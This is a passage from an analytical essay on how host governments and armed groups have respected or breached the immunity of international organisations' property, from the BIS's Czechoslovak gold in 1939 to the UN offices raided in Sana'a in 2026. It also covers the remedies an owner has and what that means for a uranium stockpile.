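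Inviolability made breaches in Jerusalem easy for other governments to recognise, and UN officials condemned each entry at once. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement* (2026), for instance, cited the Court's opinion three days after the Kalandia takeover. But no government is known to have penalised Israel specifically for taking the buildings. The United States, once UNRWA's largest donor, had frozen its funding, and more than 90 members of Congress wanted the agency dismantled. Guzman's reputational mechanism works only when those who disapprove matter to the offender, and Israel's most important ally largely shared its view of UNRWA.

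Israel's courts have not provided a remedy. Rights organisations challenged the ban in the Supreme Court in January 2025, and the court had still not ruled by the middle of 2026. Judge Palmieri took about three months to rule on the closure of the PLO's mission. The American government was also divided over that closure, whereas the Israeli government sponsored the December law itself.

Israel did not choose to host UNRWA, which was already in East Jerusalem when Israel took the territory, and the two have disagreed ever since about the refugees the agency serves. A government that had competed to host a stockpile would start with a much better opinion of the organization controlling it. The more transferable lesson is that a clear treaty, a domestic statute and a recent opinion from the International Court of Justice did not stop a government that wanted the site and expected to bear the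 consequences.

### The raids in Yemen

The Houthis captured Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014 and have governed it since. Yemen is a party to the General Convention, but most governments recognise the Houthis' opponents as its government. The UN calls the Houthis "de facto authorities", meaning they rule in practice without that recognition. The Court's statement that all parties to hostilities must respect UN premises seems to include them, though they never accepted the Convention themselves.

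The Houthis have accused UN employees of spying. On 31 August 2025 they forced their way into the World Food Programme's premises, took property and detained at least 11 UN staff. On 29 January 2026 they entered at least six unstaffed UN offices in Sana'a and removed most of the telecommunications equipment and several vehicles. United Nations in Yemen (2026) reported that they gave no reason and did not say where they were taking the goods. The UN had imported all the equipment with the required permits, but these evidently did not protect it.

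The Houthis were also refusing to let UN humanitarian flights land. They had authorised none to Sana'a for more than a month, and none to Marib, a city their opponents hold, for more than four months. These flights were the only way for staff of international aid organisations to enter or leave Houthi areas. The UN could object to the removal of its equipment, but it would therefore have struggled to send anyone to look for it.

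More losses followed as the war escalated. In September 2026 the Houthis seized a compound that several UN agencies shared in the Red Sea port of Mokha. The eight local UN staff in the area had already moved to safety. Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha* (2026) reports that some of the fuel there appeared to be out of the UN's control. (Fuel also disappeared from a UN warehouse in Ethiopia in 2022.)

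The Houthis released one UN employee in October after holding him since 2024. Later that month the UN announced that another, Mohammad al-Shami of its human rights office, had died in Houthi custody. His family learned of the death only weeks afterwards (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Demands Probe into Death of Its Employee in Houthi Custody*, 2026). By December the UN's envoy was describing the war as a "downward spiral" (Massoud, *UN envoy says Yemen war has entered 'downward spiral'*, 2026).

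Yemen is legally further from an ordinary host-country agreement than Jerusalem is, but the motive there may be closer to what a stockpile's owner fears. Israel mainly wanted UNRWA gone and the land back, whereas radios, vehicles and fuel are useful to any force at war. The Houthis also have less of a reputation to protect, because most governments already refuse to recognise them. They still need food aid for the people they govern, but that did not stop them from taking equipment from the UN's offices.

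Except for Kalandia, the UN sites taken in 2026 had no UN staff in them. This suggests that an unattended store is a poor place to keep portable goods. It doesn't prove that staff deter raids, because the UN tends to withdraw people from the places where raids are most likely.

### What the UN's totals count

The Court's opinion says UNRWA counted 907 incidents affecting its premises and the people inside them between 7 October 2023 and early September 2025. Incidents connected with the fighting affected 312 UNRWA installations. By the agency's count, at least 845 people sheltering in its buildings died.

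The UNRWA figures measure danger to UN premises better than they measure seizure. They cover one agency in one conflict, and most of the incidents arose from the war in Gaza, where the total can include both a shell hitting a school and soldiers occupying it. One building can account for several incidents. The UN's figure for Sana'a, "at least six" offices, is a minimum for a single day and counts offices rather than incidents, so it cannot be added to the UNRWA total. Neither figure includes the UN premises that nobody disturbed, so they cannot be used to calculate how often immunity fails.

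### Mali and the trucks at Gao

Mali is closer to an ordinary host, because its government had signed an agreement with the UN covering its own territory. This status-of-forces agreement, dated 1 July 2013, set the terms for a peacekeeping mission called MINUSMA. Such agreements cover soldiers and their camps in much the same way as a host-country agreement covers an office. The agreement with Mali protected the mission's premises, its freedom of movement and its right to take its equipment home.

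Military officers took power in Mali in 2020, and relations with the mission worsened. In June 2023 the government asked the peacekeepers to leave without delay. The Security Council ended their mandate on 30 June and gave them until the end of the year to withdraw. It also called on Mali to respect the 2013 agreement until they had all left. The government wanted to regain the north, above all the town of Kidal, which former rebels held. It seems to have cared more about that campaign, and about who would occupy the UN's camps, than about the generators and vehicles inside them.

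The mission assembled about 200 trucks at Gao to empty three northern camps, at Kidal, Aguelhok and Tessalit, but from 24 September the Malian authorities would not authorise them to move. Fighting had resumed in the region, so the government could plausibly claim that the roads were unsafe. Mali kept the equipment where it was by withholding a permit, without having to issue a confiscation order or enter a UN camp.

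The peacekeepers could not wait indefinitely in a war zone, so they left all three camps ahead of schedule in the second half of October. They first destroyed or disabled vehicles, ammunition, generators and other equipment they could not carry. Rebels moved into the Kidal camp as soon as the UN had gone, and the Malian army captured the town two weeks later.

By then the UN had little to bargain with. A host that values an organisation's presence has a reason to let its trucks through, but Mali had already asked the UN to leave. The loss of leverage that Vernon called the obsolescing bargain was complete in Mali before the UN began to pack. The 2013 agreement still guaranteed free movement, but the UN needed that guarantee most when the government had least reason to honour it.

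Mali is an imperfect test too. The mission's thousands of armed soldiers probably did more than inviolability to keep the army out of its camps, and the government did not fully control the roads it closed. But blocking transport would work just as well in a peaceful country. Any shipment of the IAEA's uranium, for example, would need Kazakh paperwork and a Kazakh railway.

The peacekeepers at least disabled much of their equipment so that whoever came next could not use it. They could do this because their own people were in the camps and knew how. The IAEA could hardly do the same at Oskemen, because it does not run the store and destroying the uranium would be dangerous.

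## Gold, uranium and fuel that hosts had reason to take

Mali stopped the peacekeepers' trucks but did not claim to own the equipment they were going to collect. This was withholding, in which a host prevents the owner from using or moving an asset but does not take ownership of it. Confiscation also transfers ownership, so the host can spend, burn or sell the asset. Both are forms of seizure. Governments find withholding easier to defend because they can undo it later and don't have to admit to having taken anything. An owner who needs the goods this winter may be no better off under withholding than under confiscation.

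Almost any government can use gold, enriched uranium or diesel, so a host has more reason to seize them than to seize an office. Their owners had different legal protections. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the World Food Programme are international bodies with treaty immunity. Russia, whose central bank keeps reserves in Belgium, has the sovereign immunity of a state. Iran bought a stake in an ordinary French company that had no international immunity.

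### The IMF's gold in four countries

The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. In its first three decades, members paid a quarter of their subscriptions in gold. The IMF (2022) reported that it still held around 90.5 million ounces, or 2,814 tonnes, which would be worth about $360 billion at $4,000 an ounce.

Article IX of the IMF's founding treaty protects its property from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and "any other form of seizure by executive or legislative action". Another clause frees that property from restrictions as far as the IMF's operations require, which protects better against an export ban than the General Convention's wording about "official use". The IMF treaty is a little weaker than the Convention against creditors, because it lets the IMF waive immunity from judicial process in a contract and lacks the Convention's rule that a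 waiver never extends to execution.

The treaty also spreads the gold across several countries. Under the original rules, as quoted by the bullion dealer BullionStar, at least half had to be in the country where the IMF has its main office, the United States, and at least 40 percent in four other countries. BullionStar's *The IMF's Gold Depositories* gives the original list of depositories as New York, London, Shanghai, Paris and Bombay. The current list names the United States, the United Kingdom, France and India. Dividing the gold limits what any of the three smaller hosts could take, but an American seizure could have taken half the IMF's gold or more.

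In an emergency, the IMF's Executive Board may move any or all of the gold to a place where it can be "adequately protected". This power is useful if war is approaching and the host is willing to help, but the board would have to use it before relations with the host broke down. Each member also guarantees the IMF against loss if the depository that member chose fails or defaults. If a central bank refused to hand over the gold, the IMF could argue that this was a default and that the host owed it the gold's value.

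No host is known to have interfered with the IMF's gold. India had perhaps the strongest motive in 1991, when it was so short of foreign currency that it flew about 47 tonnes of its own gold to London as security for loans. The IMF had earlier moved some of its gold in India to Nagpur. If that gold was still there in 1991, as the rule on depositories suggests, India pledged its own bars and left the IMF's alone. But India was also borrowing from the IMF that year and could hardly have seized its lender's gold, and a foreign central bank would not have openly accepted that gold as India's security.

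The United States can lawfully block any sale of the IMF's gold, because a sale requires 85 percent of the members' votes and the United States holds more than 15 percent.

### A valid order for stolen gold

The BIS, in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank for central banks. Governments set it up in 1930 to handle Germany's reparations for the First World War. Article 10 of its *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) makes its property immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure and confiscation. It also rules out restrictions on importing or exporting gold. Unlike the General Convention, the article also covers everything that customers entrust to the BIS.

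The BIS had no vault, so it kept gold at central banks in other countries. The Swiss charter could not bind those countries, so a separate agreement of 1930 and a protocol of 1936 extended the immunity to them. Seventeen governments were party to the original agreement, according to the Bank of England's internal history of the war years.

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. The next day, Britain's finance minister, Sir John Simon, told Parliament that the government had asked the Bank of England not to make exceptional transfers of Czechoslovak gold without consulting it (Hansard, 1939). On 18 March, two directors of the National Bank of Czechoslovakia signed an order to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) to transfer gold to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak monetary gold* (Michálek, 2017) cites a letter in which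 one of the directors, after escaping to Paris, confirmed that they had signed under pressure.

The BIS passed the order, for 1,845 bars weighing 23.1 tonnes, to London, according to its *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997). The Bank of England had only to move the bars between two BIS accounts, from number 2 to number 17. The Bank's war history says that the staff were fairly sure number 2 was Czechoslovak and believed number 17 was German. They transferred gold worth about £5.6 million on 21 March and a little more on the 22nd. By the end of the month, the Reichsbank had disposed of all of it. About £4 million went to the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and the Reichsbank sold the rest in London.

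BIS officials said the order's correct signature had obliged them to act, according to *Obliged to Act*, a May 1939 newspaper report in Papers Past. The BIS's own history says it emerged later that the Czechs had acted under duress. But according to the historian David Blaazer, whose research Ash (2018) summarises in *Venezuela, Nazi Gold and BIS Account No.17*, by 18 March London and Basel had both received a warning from the Czech bank that it would give any such order under duress and that they should ignore it. On 22 March, the governor of the Bank of France proposed a joint protest to the BIS's president. The Bank of England's governor, Montagu Norman, refused because he thought it wrong and dangerous for board members to put political pressure on the president.

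Newspapers reported the transfer in May, about two months after it took place. On 23 May, according to Hansard, Simon told Parliament that the Treasury had heard indirectly of the German request and had looked for a way to stop it, but found none. On 5 June he said that the government could not intervene, even by passing a new law, "unless we are prepared to break treaties that we have signed". Several members were furious. Harold Macmillan, a future prime minister, asked whether Britain could take the matter to the arbitral tribunal that the 1930 agreement provided for, and Simon replied that he knew of no legal dispute to put before it.

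Simon's ministry was meanwhile holding Czechoslovak assets worth between £14 million and £15 million, according to Hansard. An act of Parliament had been enough to block them because they had no treaty immunity. According to an article on the website of CIBUK, a British campaign group, the Germans had also forced the Czech bank's directors to send a second order, for gold held in their bank's name at the Bank of England. The block stopped this order. Czechoslovakia therefore kept that gold for the time being, even though it lacked the legal protection of the gold already lost.

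Immunity protected the BIS's freedom to carry out its customers' orders. It did not protect a customer whose officials had been forced to sign an order, and it prevented a sympathetic host from helping. The same could happen to a stockpile of uranium or chips if an invader or a hostile host could coerce whoever is authorised to release it. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring a second approval from officials in another country and by letting the custodian refuse an order it has reason to think was given under threat.

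Britain's conduct is nonetheless some of the better evidence that immunity can restrain a government. Ministers had the means and strong political reasons to stop the transfer, but they concluded that their treaties forbade it. The evidence is weaker because the law was not their only reason. Simon also warned that London would not long remain the world's banking centre if its banks disobeyed their customers, and critics at the time suspected the government of still trying to appease Germany.

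Czechoslovakia then had to wait decades for compensation. After the war, the United States, Britain and France set up a commission to divide the gold recovered from Germany among the countries that had lost it. Michálek reports that the commission recognised Czechoslovakia's claim, but American pressure held up delivery until 1982. Washington and London wanted compensation for their own citizens' property claims first, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. The American claims alone came to more than $110 million with interest. Neither government said it owned the gold, but both withheld it to make Czechoslovakia pay these property claims.

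### The BIS's immunity in wartime

Almost as soon as Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, the Treasury told Norman that the government did not feel bound to observe the BIS's full immunities in wartime, even though Article 10 expressly mentions war. Norman objected on 4 September that nobody had expressed such doubts in public, and that the decision would surprise neutral states and give Germany useful propaganda.

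The government went ahead and told the Bank of England not to carry out any BIS order without consulting the Treasury, which would approve one only if satisfied that it was unlikely to help the enemy. Officials called this a "stop" pending investigation, promised to let through orders shown to be for neutral countries, and confiscated nothing. They evidently cared how neutrals would see the decision, as Guzman's theory of reputation would predict, but that concern affected only how they limited the immunity. In March they had let £5.6 million in gold go to Germany because of the treaties. The same treaties were still in force six months later, but Britain was in much greater danger.

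The BIS had prepared for war mainly by moving gold early. From October 1938 to June 1940, it shipped about 130 tonnes to New York for eight countries' central banks, according to the BIS's *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997). It also arranged exchanges, in which a central bank gave up gold in one city for the same weight in another, so the gold did not have to be shipped. The BIS's *Note on gold shipments* counts 424 tonnes shipped or exchanged between June 1938 and May 1945, more than 70 percent of it before the war began. For owners who got their gold out of Europe in time, the shipments probably gave better protection than Article 10.

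New York was safe from the German army, but the United States had not accepted the BIS's immunity. Before the war it had rejected a proposal by several members to guarantee free movement of the bank's funds in war and peace. In July 1942 it refused to let the BIS move $1 million from New York to the Swiss National Bank, because officials feared that Germany and its allies might gain control of the BIS. The American government report *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets* describes the eventual settlement. The BIS had received gold from the Reichsbank during the war, and investigators later traced part of it to the central banks of Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy. American officials offered to unblock the BIS's assets if it settled the question of that gold. In May 1948 the BIS agreed to give up 3,740 kilograms of gold.

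In April 1945 the Reichsbank set aside about 1.5 tonnes of gold for the BIS at Konstanz, just across the German border, as an advance payment of interest. The authorities in Switzerland, the BIS's host, refused to let it in. On its face, Article 10 forbade this, because it rules out restrictions on gold imports. But Germany was weeks from defeat and known to be paying its debts with stolen gold, and few governments would have blamed the Swiss.

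### Iran's share of a French enrichment plant

In 1973 France and several other European countries founded the company Eurodif to enrich uranium at Tricastin, in the south of France. Sweden soon dropped out, and Iran, then ruled by the Shah, took its place. Iran owned 40 percent of a joint Franco-Iranian company that held a quarter of Eurodif, which gave it an indirect stake of 10 percent and a right to a tenth of the plant's output. Iran also lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion towards construction.

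Iran's new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution and stopped paying into the project. Eurodif claimed heavy damages for the cancelled orders. When Iran later asked for enriched uranium, France refused to deliver any. France's motives by then included Eurodif's claim, worry about how a revolutionary government might use the uranium, and French support for Iraq in its war with Iran.

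The company had no treaty immunity, and Iran's immunity as a state gave it little protection. Eurodif asked the French courts to freeze Iran's right to be repaid the $1 billion. A Paris appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982 because of sovereign immunity, but France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in March 1984. It held that a foreign state normally has immunity from execution, but can lose it for an asset assigned to the commercial activity that gave rise to the claim. Iran had made the loan for the enrichment project, and the claim arose from the same project.

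The General Convention contains no such exception for commercial property. If an international body had made the loan under that treaty's terms, Eurodif could not have frozen the repayment. But Iran would probably still not have received any uranium, because France could have refused an export licence or ordered the company not to deliver, as a government can with any plant on its soil.

Iran and France settled in stages. France repaid $330 million in November 1986 and another $300 million a year later, and the two governments reached a final agreement in December 1991. Iran received about $1.6 billion in all, including interest, and kept its indirect shareholding, but never got any enriched uranium from Eurodif. Law played only a small part in the repayment. Pro-Iranian groups had been holding French hostages in Lebanon and had bombed shops and streets in Paris, and many accounts of the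 period link that violence partly to the unpaid loan.

Iran put its money into the Eurodif enrichment plant before it was built, so it was on the losing side of the obsolescing bargain, in which investors lose bargaining power once their money is committed. After more than a decade, it got its money back instead of the fuel it had wanted. Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The IAEA's LEU Bank is meant to make such decisions unnecessary.

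### Twelve fuel tankers in Mekelle

By August 2022 Ethiopia's government had been at war with the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF) for almost two years. The TPLF controlled Mekelle, the capital of the northern region of Tigray. The government had cut off most supplies to the region, and fuel was extremely scarce. Nearly half of the region's people were severely short of food, and the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, needed diesel for the trucks that took food to the villages.

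On the morning of 24 August, as a five-month truce collapsed, Tigrayan forces entered the agency's compound and took 12 full tankers holding about 570,000 litres. The UN's spokesman announced the theft the same day and said that staff had tried to prevent it. The agency's head, David Beasley, demanded the fuel back, and the United States and the Ethiopian government also condemned the seizure. The Tigrayan authorities replied that they had lent the agency more than 600,000 litres months earlier and were collecting what it owed them.

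The General Convention covers the World Food Programme as part of the UN, and Ethiopia is a party to it, so even a real debt would not have justified taking the fuel. But the TPLF was not the government that had joined the Convention, and no court in Mekelle could have made it comply.

There is no sign that the TPLF ever returned the fuel, and an army can burn that much diesel quickly. The UN had few ways to respond. It could have threatened to stop deliveries, but this would have hurt hungry people more than the soldiers who took the tankers. Like the Houthis, the TPLF needed the UN's food aid and took its property anyway. Mutual dependence does little to restrain one side when it can count on the other to keep working after a breach.

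### Russia's reserves in Belgium

Western governments immobilised about €300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. EU countries hold around €210 billion of this, including some €185 billion in Brussels at Euroclear, a company that keeps securities for banks and governments. Most of the bonds in these reserves have since matured, so Euroclear now holds mainly cash. Belgium has no host-country agreement with Russia's central bank, which relies on state immunity for protection.

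International law gives a central bank's property abroad strong protection from execution, but lawyers disagree about whether this restrains governments as well as courts. The freeze on Russia's money can also be defended as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes in response to another's breach of international law. A countermeasure must aim to end the breach and be reversible as far as possible. Lawyers also disagree about whether countries other than the direct victim may take countermeasures. If they may, the freeze fits the definition fairly well because Russia could get the money back, while confiscation fits badly because it is meant to be final.

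Belgium's objections were largely financial. Its prime minister, Bart De Wever, feared that Belgium could have to repay the whole sum if a tribunal later ruled for Russia. A 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union gave Russian investors a possible route to arbitration. Euroclear warned of damage to its business, and the European Central Bank worried that other governments would move their reserves out of euros. Moscow could also retaliate by seizing around €17 billion that belonged to Euroclear's customers and was stuck in Russia.

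The European Commission proposed a middle course between freezing Russia's money and confiscating it. Under its plan of late 2025, Euroclear would have lent the Russian cash it held to the EU, which would have lent it to Ukraine. Ukraine would have repaid only if Russia paid reparations, and Russia would have kept its claim on Euroclear. Belgium wanted the other members to share the risk without limit, but they were unwilling. On 19 December 2025 the EU's leaders agreed instead to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets, but reserved the right to use the Russian money later to repay the loan.

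A week earlier, the EU had indefinitely banned the return of the reserves. Until then, it had renewed the freeze every six months, and any member could have ended it by voting against renewal. Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court for about 18 trillion roubles. As of early December 2026, the EU is not known to have confiscated the reserves or returned them.

Since 2024, the EU has taken most of Euroclear's net profits on the Russian cash to help Ukraine. At 2 percent interest, €185 billion earns €3.7 billion a year. The EU's lawyers argue that the profits belong to Euroclear, because it owes Russia no interest on blocked balances. Russia calls this theft. A host that withholds income-earning property long enough can collect much of its value without claiming to own it.

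### Law, mutual dependence and the host's interest

| Asset and owner | Legal protection | Amount | Motive to seize it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF gold | Founding treaty | 2,814 tonnes in four countries | Its value, especially to India in 1991 | No known interference |
| Czechoslovak gold at the BIS, 1939 | BIS charter and protocols | 23.1 tonnes | Britain wanted to keep it from Germany | Britain let the transfer go ahead |
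| BIS assets in wartime | The same in Britain; none accepted by the United States | All BIS orders in London; $1 million in the 1942 request | To deny money to the enemy | Withheld |
| Iran's stake in Eurodif | None for the company; state immunity for Iran's loan | A tenth of output and a $1 billion loan | Unpaid orders, proliferation, the Iran–Iraq war | Uranium withheld; money repaid by 1991 |
| World Food Programme fuel | General Convention | 570,000 litres | Scarcity in wartime | Taken and apparently not returned |
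| Russian central bank reserves | State immunity | About €185 billion at Euroclear | To pay for Ukraine's defence and put pressure on Russia | Withheld; profits taken |

Law best explains Britain's restraint in the spring of 1939, when the government wanted to stop the transfer but its lawyers said it could not. Law also helps explain why the EU has not taken the principal of Russia's frozen assets, although it is hard to separate respect for the rule from fear of lawsuits and lost business. Mutual dependence explains the safety of the IMF's gold better than the immunity clause or a lack of temptation does. The hosts are members that vote on the IMF's decisions and may need its loans, and a host that seized the bars would have trouble selling them.

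In the other three cases, the host's or armed group's own interest prevailed. Britain set aside a clause that expressly mentioned war as soon as war began, France withheld uranium from a government it distrusted, and the TPLF took fuel it needed that day. These well-known episodes were picked because somebody had a motive to interfere, so they don't show how often immunity fails. They do suggest that immunity protects much less when a government believes its security is at stake, as the sceptics expect.

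Nearly all the governments and armed groups that interfered gave a legal reason, and some of the reasons were good. Britain said that the immunities did not fully apply in wartime, Eurodif had its claim for damages, the TPLF cited a debt, and the EU has the law of countermeasures. Henkin's observation that governments look for an excuse before they break a promise fits these cases well, even that of the TPLF, an armed movement.

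The governments withheld assets, and only the TPLF took one outright. The kind of asset may explain this better than scruple does. A government can keep gold or money from an enemy by blocking it, and can still use it to bargain forty years later, as Czechoslovakia found. Diesel, however, is useful only if someone burns it. A host that wanted to use a stockpile itself would have to go further than Britain, France or Belgium did, which would make the breach more obvious. A host that only wanted to stop others from using it could refuse an export licence without breaking any seals.

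## How a host can end an agreement, and what follows a breach

A government that no longer wants an international body's property on its soil can ask the owner to remove it, rather than seizing it or blocking its export. Many host-country agreements allow this on notice, and even where the text is less clear, a body can hardly stay once the host stops cooperating. In 1967, for example, Egypt told the UN to remove a peacekeeping force that had been there for more than ten years, and the UN had to comply.

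### Egypt's withdrawal of consent in 1967

The UN Emergency Force arrived in Egypt in November 1956, after Israel, Britain and France had invaded. Egypt wanted an assurance that the soldiers would leave whenever it asked, but Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, wanted them to stay until they had finished their task. In a private memorandum, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1957), Hammarskjöld describes arguing about this with President Gamal Abdel Nasser for seven hours and threatening three times to withdraw the troops. They settled on a short text. Egypt declared that in exercising its sovereign rights over the force it would be guided, "in good faith", by its acceptance of the resolution that had created the force. The UN said it was willing to keep the force there until the task was complete.

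Hammarskjöld believed this limited Egypt's freedom. In his view, if Egypt asked the force to leave, the General Assembly would consider whether the force's task was complete. If the Assembly decided it was not and Egypt still insisted, Egypt would be breaking the agreement. But the text did not set out this procedure. Hammarskjöld had thought Egypt would never explicitly promise to let the Assembly decide.

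On the evening of 16 May 1967, an Egyptian officer handed the force's commander a letter demanding that he withdraw his troops from the border. The commander refused to act without orders from New York. U Thant, who had succeeded Hammarskjöld, insisted that such a request had to come from the government. Egyptian soldiers had pushed UN sentries out of several posts by the time the government's request came, at noon on 18 May, New York time. Thant agreed to it about seven hours later, after consulting an advisory committee and the countries that had supplied the troops.

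Many people accused Thant of giving in too quickly. In reports published by the United Nations (1967), he replied that Hammarskjöld's memorandum was a private paper that neither Egypt nor the Assembly had seen. The task mentioned in the 1956 good-faith declaration was to secure and supervise the end of the fighting. The force did not become a buffer along the border with Israel until 1957, so Thant thought the declaration did not cover that role. A week after the declaration came out, Egypt's foreign minister had also told the Assembly that a fire brigade can't claim the right to decide when to leave the house.

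Lawyers could dispute Thant's reading, but the practical case for leaving was much stronger. The force had 3,378 people and no mandate to fight the Egyptian army. Two of the governments that had contributed troops soon announced that they would withdraw them, and Thant thought it would be impossible to supply a force that Egypt no longer wanted. War broke out on 5 June, before most of the troops had left, and fifteen members of the force died in it.

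Egypt's request concerned only the force's presence and made no claim to its vehicles and stores. Thant's reply provided for removing or disposing of them, but the UN lost many after Israel captured Gaza. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Answers Charges Troops Looted UNEF Stores in Gaza Strip*, Thant reported that Israeli soldiers had driven off every working UN vehicle and that everything movable had gone from the depots at Rafah. Israel disputed his report, and he conceded that local people had done some of the looting. The UN still owned the goods and planned to claim compensation, but it had nobody to guard them once the troops had gone.

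### The World Health Organization's office in Alexandria

Egypt was on the other side of a similar dispute twelve years later, when it wanted an international organisation to stay. After Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel in March 1979, other Arab governments wanted to punish it by moving the regional office of the World Health Organization (WHO) out of Alexandria. A sub-committee of the WHO's members in the region recommended the move on 11 May, according to the International Court of Justice.

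The WHO's 1951 agreement with Egypt allowed either side to ask for a revision. If a year of negotiations failed, either could end the agreement on two years' notice. Supporters of quickly moving the WHO's regional office out of Egypt argued that this clause covered changes to the office's privileges but not its location. Opponents argued that "revise" could cover the whole arrangement, including the location. The WHO asked the International Court of Justice whether the clause applied.

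The International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of Agreement* (1980) leaves that question open. The judges found, by twelve votes to one, that Egypt and the WHO had certain duties whatever the clause meant, because a host and an international organisation must cooperate in good faith:

- They must consult each other about the conditions on which the office could move and how.
- If the office is to move, they must negotiate arrangements that keep the move orderly and do as little harm as possible to the WHO's work and Egypt's interests.
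- Whichever of them wants the move must give the other reasonable notice.

The Court didn't fix a period of notice. It pointed to other host-country agreements, some of which required six months and some a year. It also pointed to the general law of treaties, which requires at least twelve months where a right to leave is only implied. The reasonable period depends on the case. A few months might be enough to clear out an office, but not to find another country willing to take 90 tonnes of uranium.

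The opinion does not oblige a state to remain a host permanently. The judges observed that a state has the sovereign power to decide whether to accept an organisation's office, and that the organisation has a right to choose its location. The duties limit how either may end the arrangement. Although the dispute was about an organisation that might leave, the Court placed the duty of notice on whichever party wanted the change, so it should apply equally to a host that wants the organisation to leave. By that standard, the two days between the Egyptian army's first demand and the government's formal request in 1967 look very short, though a peacekeeping force on a tense border is in a very different position from a health office.

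The judges also expected the WHO to need its immunities in full during the move. Those immunities would be especially important for a stockpile, which is most exposed when relations with the host have broken down and the goods are still in the country. The UN's headquarters agreement with the United States ends if the UN leaves, except for the provisions the UN needs to wind up its work and dispose of its property. The LEU Bank's agreement has similar winding-up rules. Other drafters had evidently been less careful, because the Court advised them to pay closer attention to such clauses in future.

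The regional office stayed in Alexandria for another two decades and then moved to Cairo.

### Permission to stay is separate from ownership

A host that withdraws its permission for an international body to be there doesn't acquire anything the body has brought with it. The General Convention's protection of UN property applies whether or not the host still wants the UN in the country. Mali was entitled to ask the peacekeepers to leave in 2023, but this didn't entitle it to stop the trucks that were going to collect their equipment.

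Other governments can therefore tell fairly easily whether a host that has given notice is ending the agreement or seizing the goods, by checking whether it issues the export licences and lets the train leave.

A host might give an owner 30 days to remove a stockpile that takes six months to move, and then declare whatever is left abandoned. The WHO opinion would help the owner argue that the notice was unreasonable, but a clause in the agreement would be safer. It could provide that the owner keeps its title and immunity after the deadline, and that the host must keep protecting the goods until they have left.

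### What the owner can do if the host keeps the goods

Section 30 of the General Convention, as published by the United Nations, deals with disputes. When the UN disagrees with a member, the procedure has four steps:

1. The two sides disagree about what the convention means or how it applies, and don't agree on another way to settle the matter.
2. The UN can't sue, because only states can be parties to a case before the International Court of Justice. Instead, a UN body with the necessary authority, such as the General Assembly, asks the Court for an advisory opinion.
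3. The Court receives arguments and gives its opinion.
4. Both sides must accept the opinion "as decisive", although advisory opinions don't ordinarily bind anyone.

The Secretary-General can't request an advisory opinion alone. António Guterres warned Israel in January 2026 that he could take it to the Court over the UNRWA compound, but he would have needed the Assembly or another authorised body to make the request. The procedure is also slow for an emergency. The WHO waited seven months for its opinion, and the Court took ten months to give its 2025 opinion on Israel's obligations.

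A host can also avoid the last step by rejecting Section 30 when it joins the convention. Romania had done so before it prevented Dumitru Mazilu, a UN human rights expert, from travelling to Geneva, so the UN's Economic and Social Council based its request for an advisory opinion on the Charter alone. In *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention on the Privileges* (1989), the International Court of Justice answered despite Romania's objection, but Romania had no treaty obligation to treat the answer as decisive. There is some doubt about whether the convention makes the Court's answer to the General Assembly's request about Israel decisive. The resolution, as published by the United Nations, noted that a "difference" over the convention might exist, but the question it put to the Court did not mention Section 30.

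Another government may have a stronger remedy. Section 30 refers "all differences" over the convention to the Court, so one member could presumably sue another that had seized UN property. The suing state would have to persuade the judges that it had a legal interest in goods belonging to the UN. If it succeeded, the Court could issue binding interim orders within weeks and eventually order the host to return the property. The Security Council can enforce such a judgment, but any of its five permanent members can veto enforcement. Members of a new custodian outside the UN could sue in this way only if the custodian's own treaty had a similar clause.

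Host-country agreements usually provide for arbitration. A tribunal can order the return of property if the agreement gives it that power, and its decision binds the host, but the decision may come too late. Appointing the LEU Bank's arbitrators could take a year, and the United States declined to take part in arbitration over the Palestinian mission in 1988. An agreement would better protect a stockpile's owner if it let an outside official appoint missing arbitrators within days and let the tribunal order the host not to move the goods in the meantime.

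Members can also take away some of the host's rights in the organisation. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to suspend a member against which the Security Council has taken enforcement action, or to expel one that persistently violates the Charter. Both steps need the Council's recommendation, so a permanent member can block them. The UN has never used either. The IAEA can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote of its members on the board's recommendation, with no veto. Suspension might worry Kazakhstan, which sells uranium to much of the world, but it matters little to a government that already wants to leave, as North Korea did when it gave up its IAEA membership in 1994.

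Sanctions by other states can put much more pressure on the host, because trade and frozen assets may be worth far more to it than the stockpile. Governments can also hold the host's property until it returns what it took, much as Britain and the United States delayed returning Czechoslovakia's gold until Czechoslovakia paid their citizens' claims. The Security Council can require every UN member to impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes the resolution. Otherwise, each government decides for itself, and some of the host's allies and customers will probably refuse.

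| Response | Can it produce an order to return the goods? | What makes the host comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory opinion under Section 30 | No, but it can establish that the host has a duty to return them | Political pressure |
| Case between states at the Court | Yes, and it is binding | The Security Council, unless a member vetoes action |
| Arbitration | Yes, if the agreement allows it | Political pressure |
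| Loss of membership rights | No | The value of membership to the host |
| Sanctions | Only if the Security Council adds a demand | The cost of the sanctions |

A court or tribunal can legally oblige the host to return the stockpile, but if the host refuses, the owner depends on what other governments are willing to do.

### The International Law Commission's guidelines

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, has drafted twelve guidelines on disputes that involve international organisations. It adopted them on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). The guidelines are recommendations, and the Commission can still change them on second reading.

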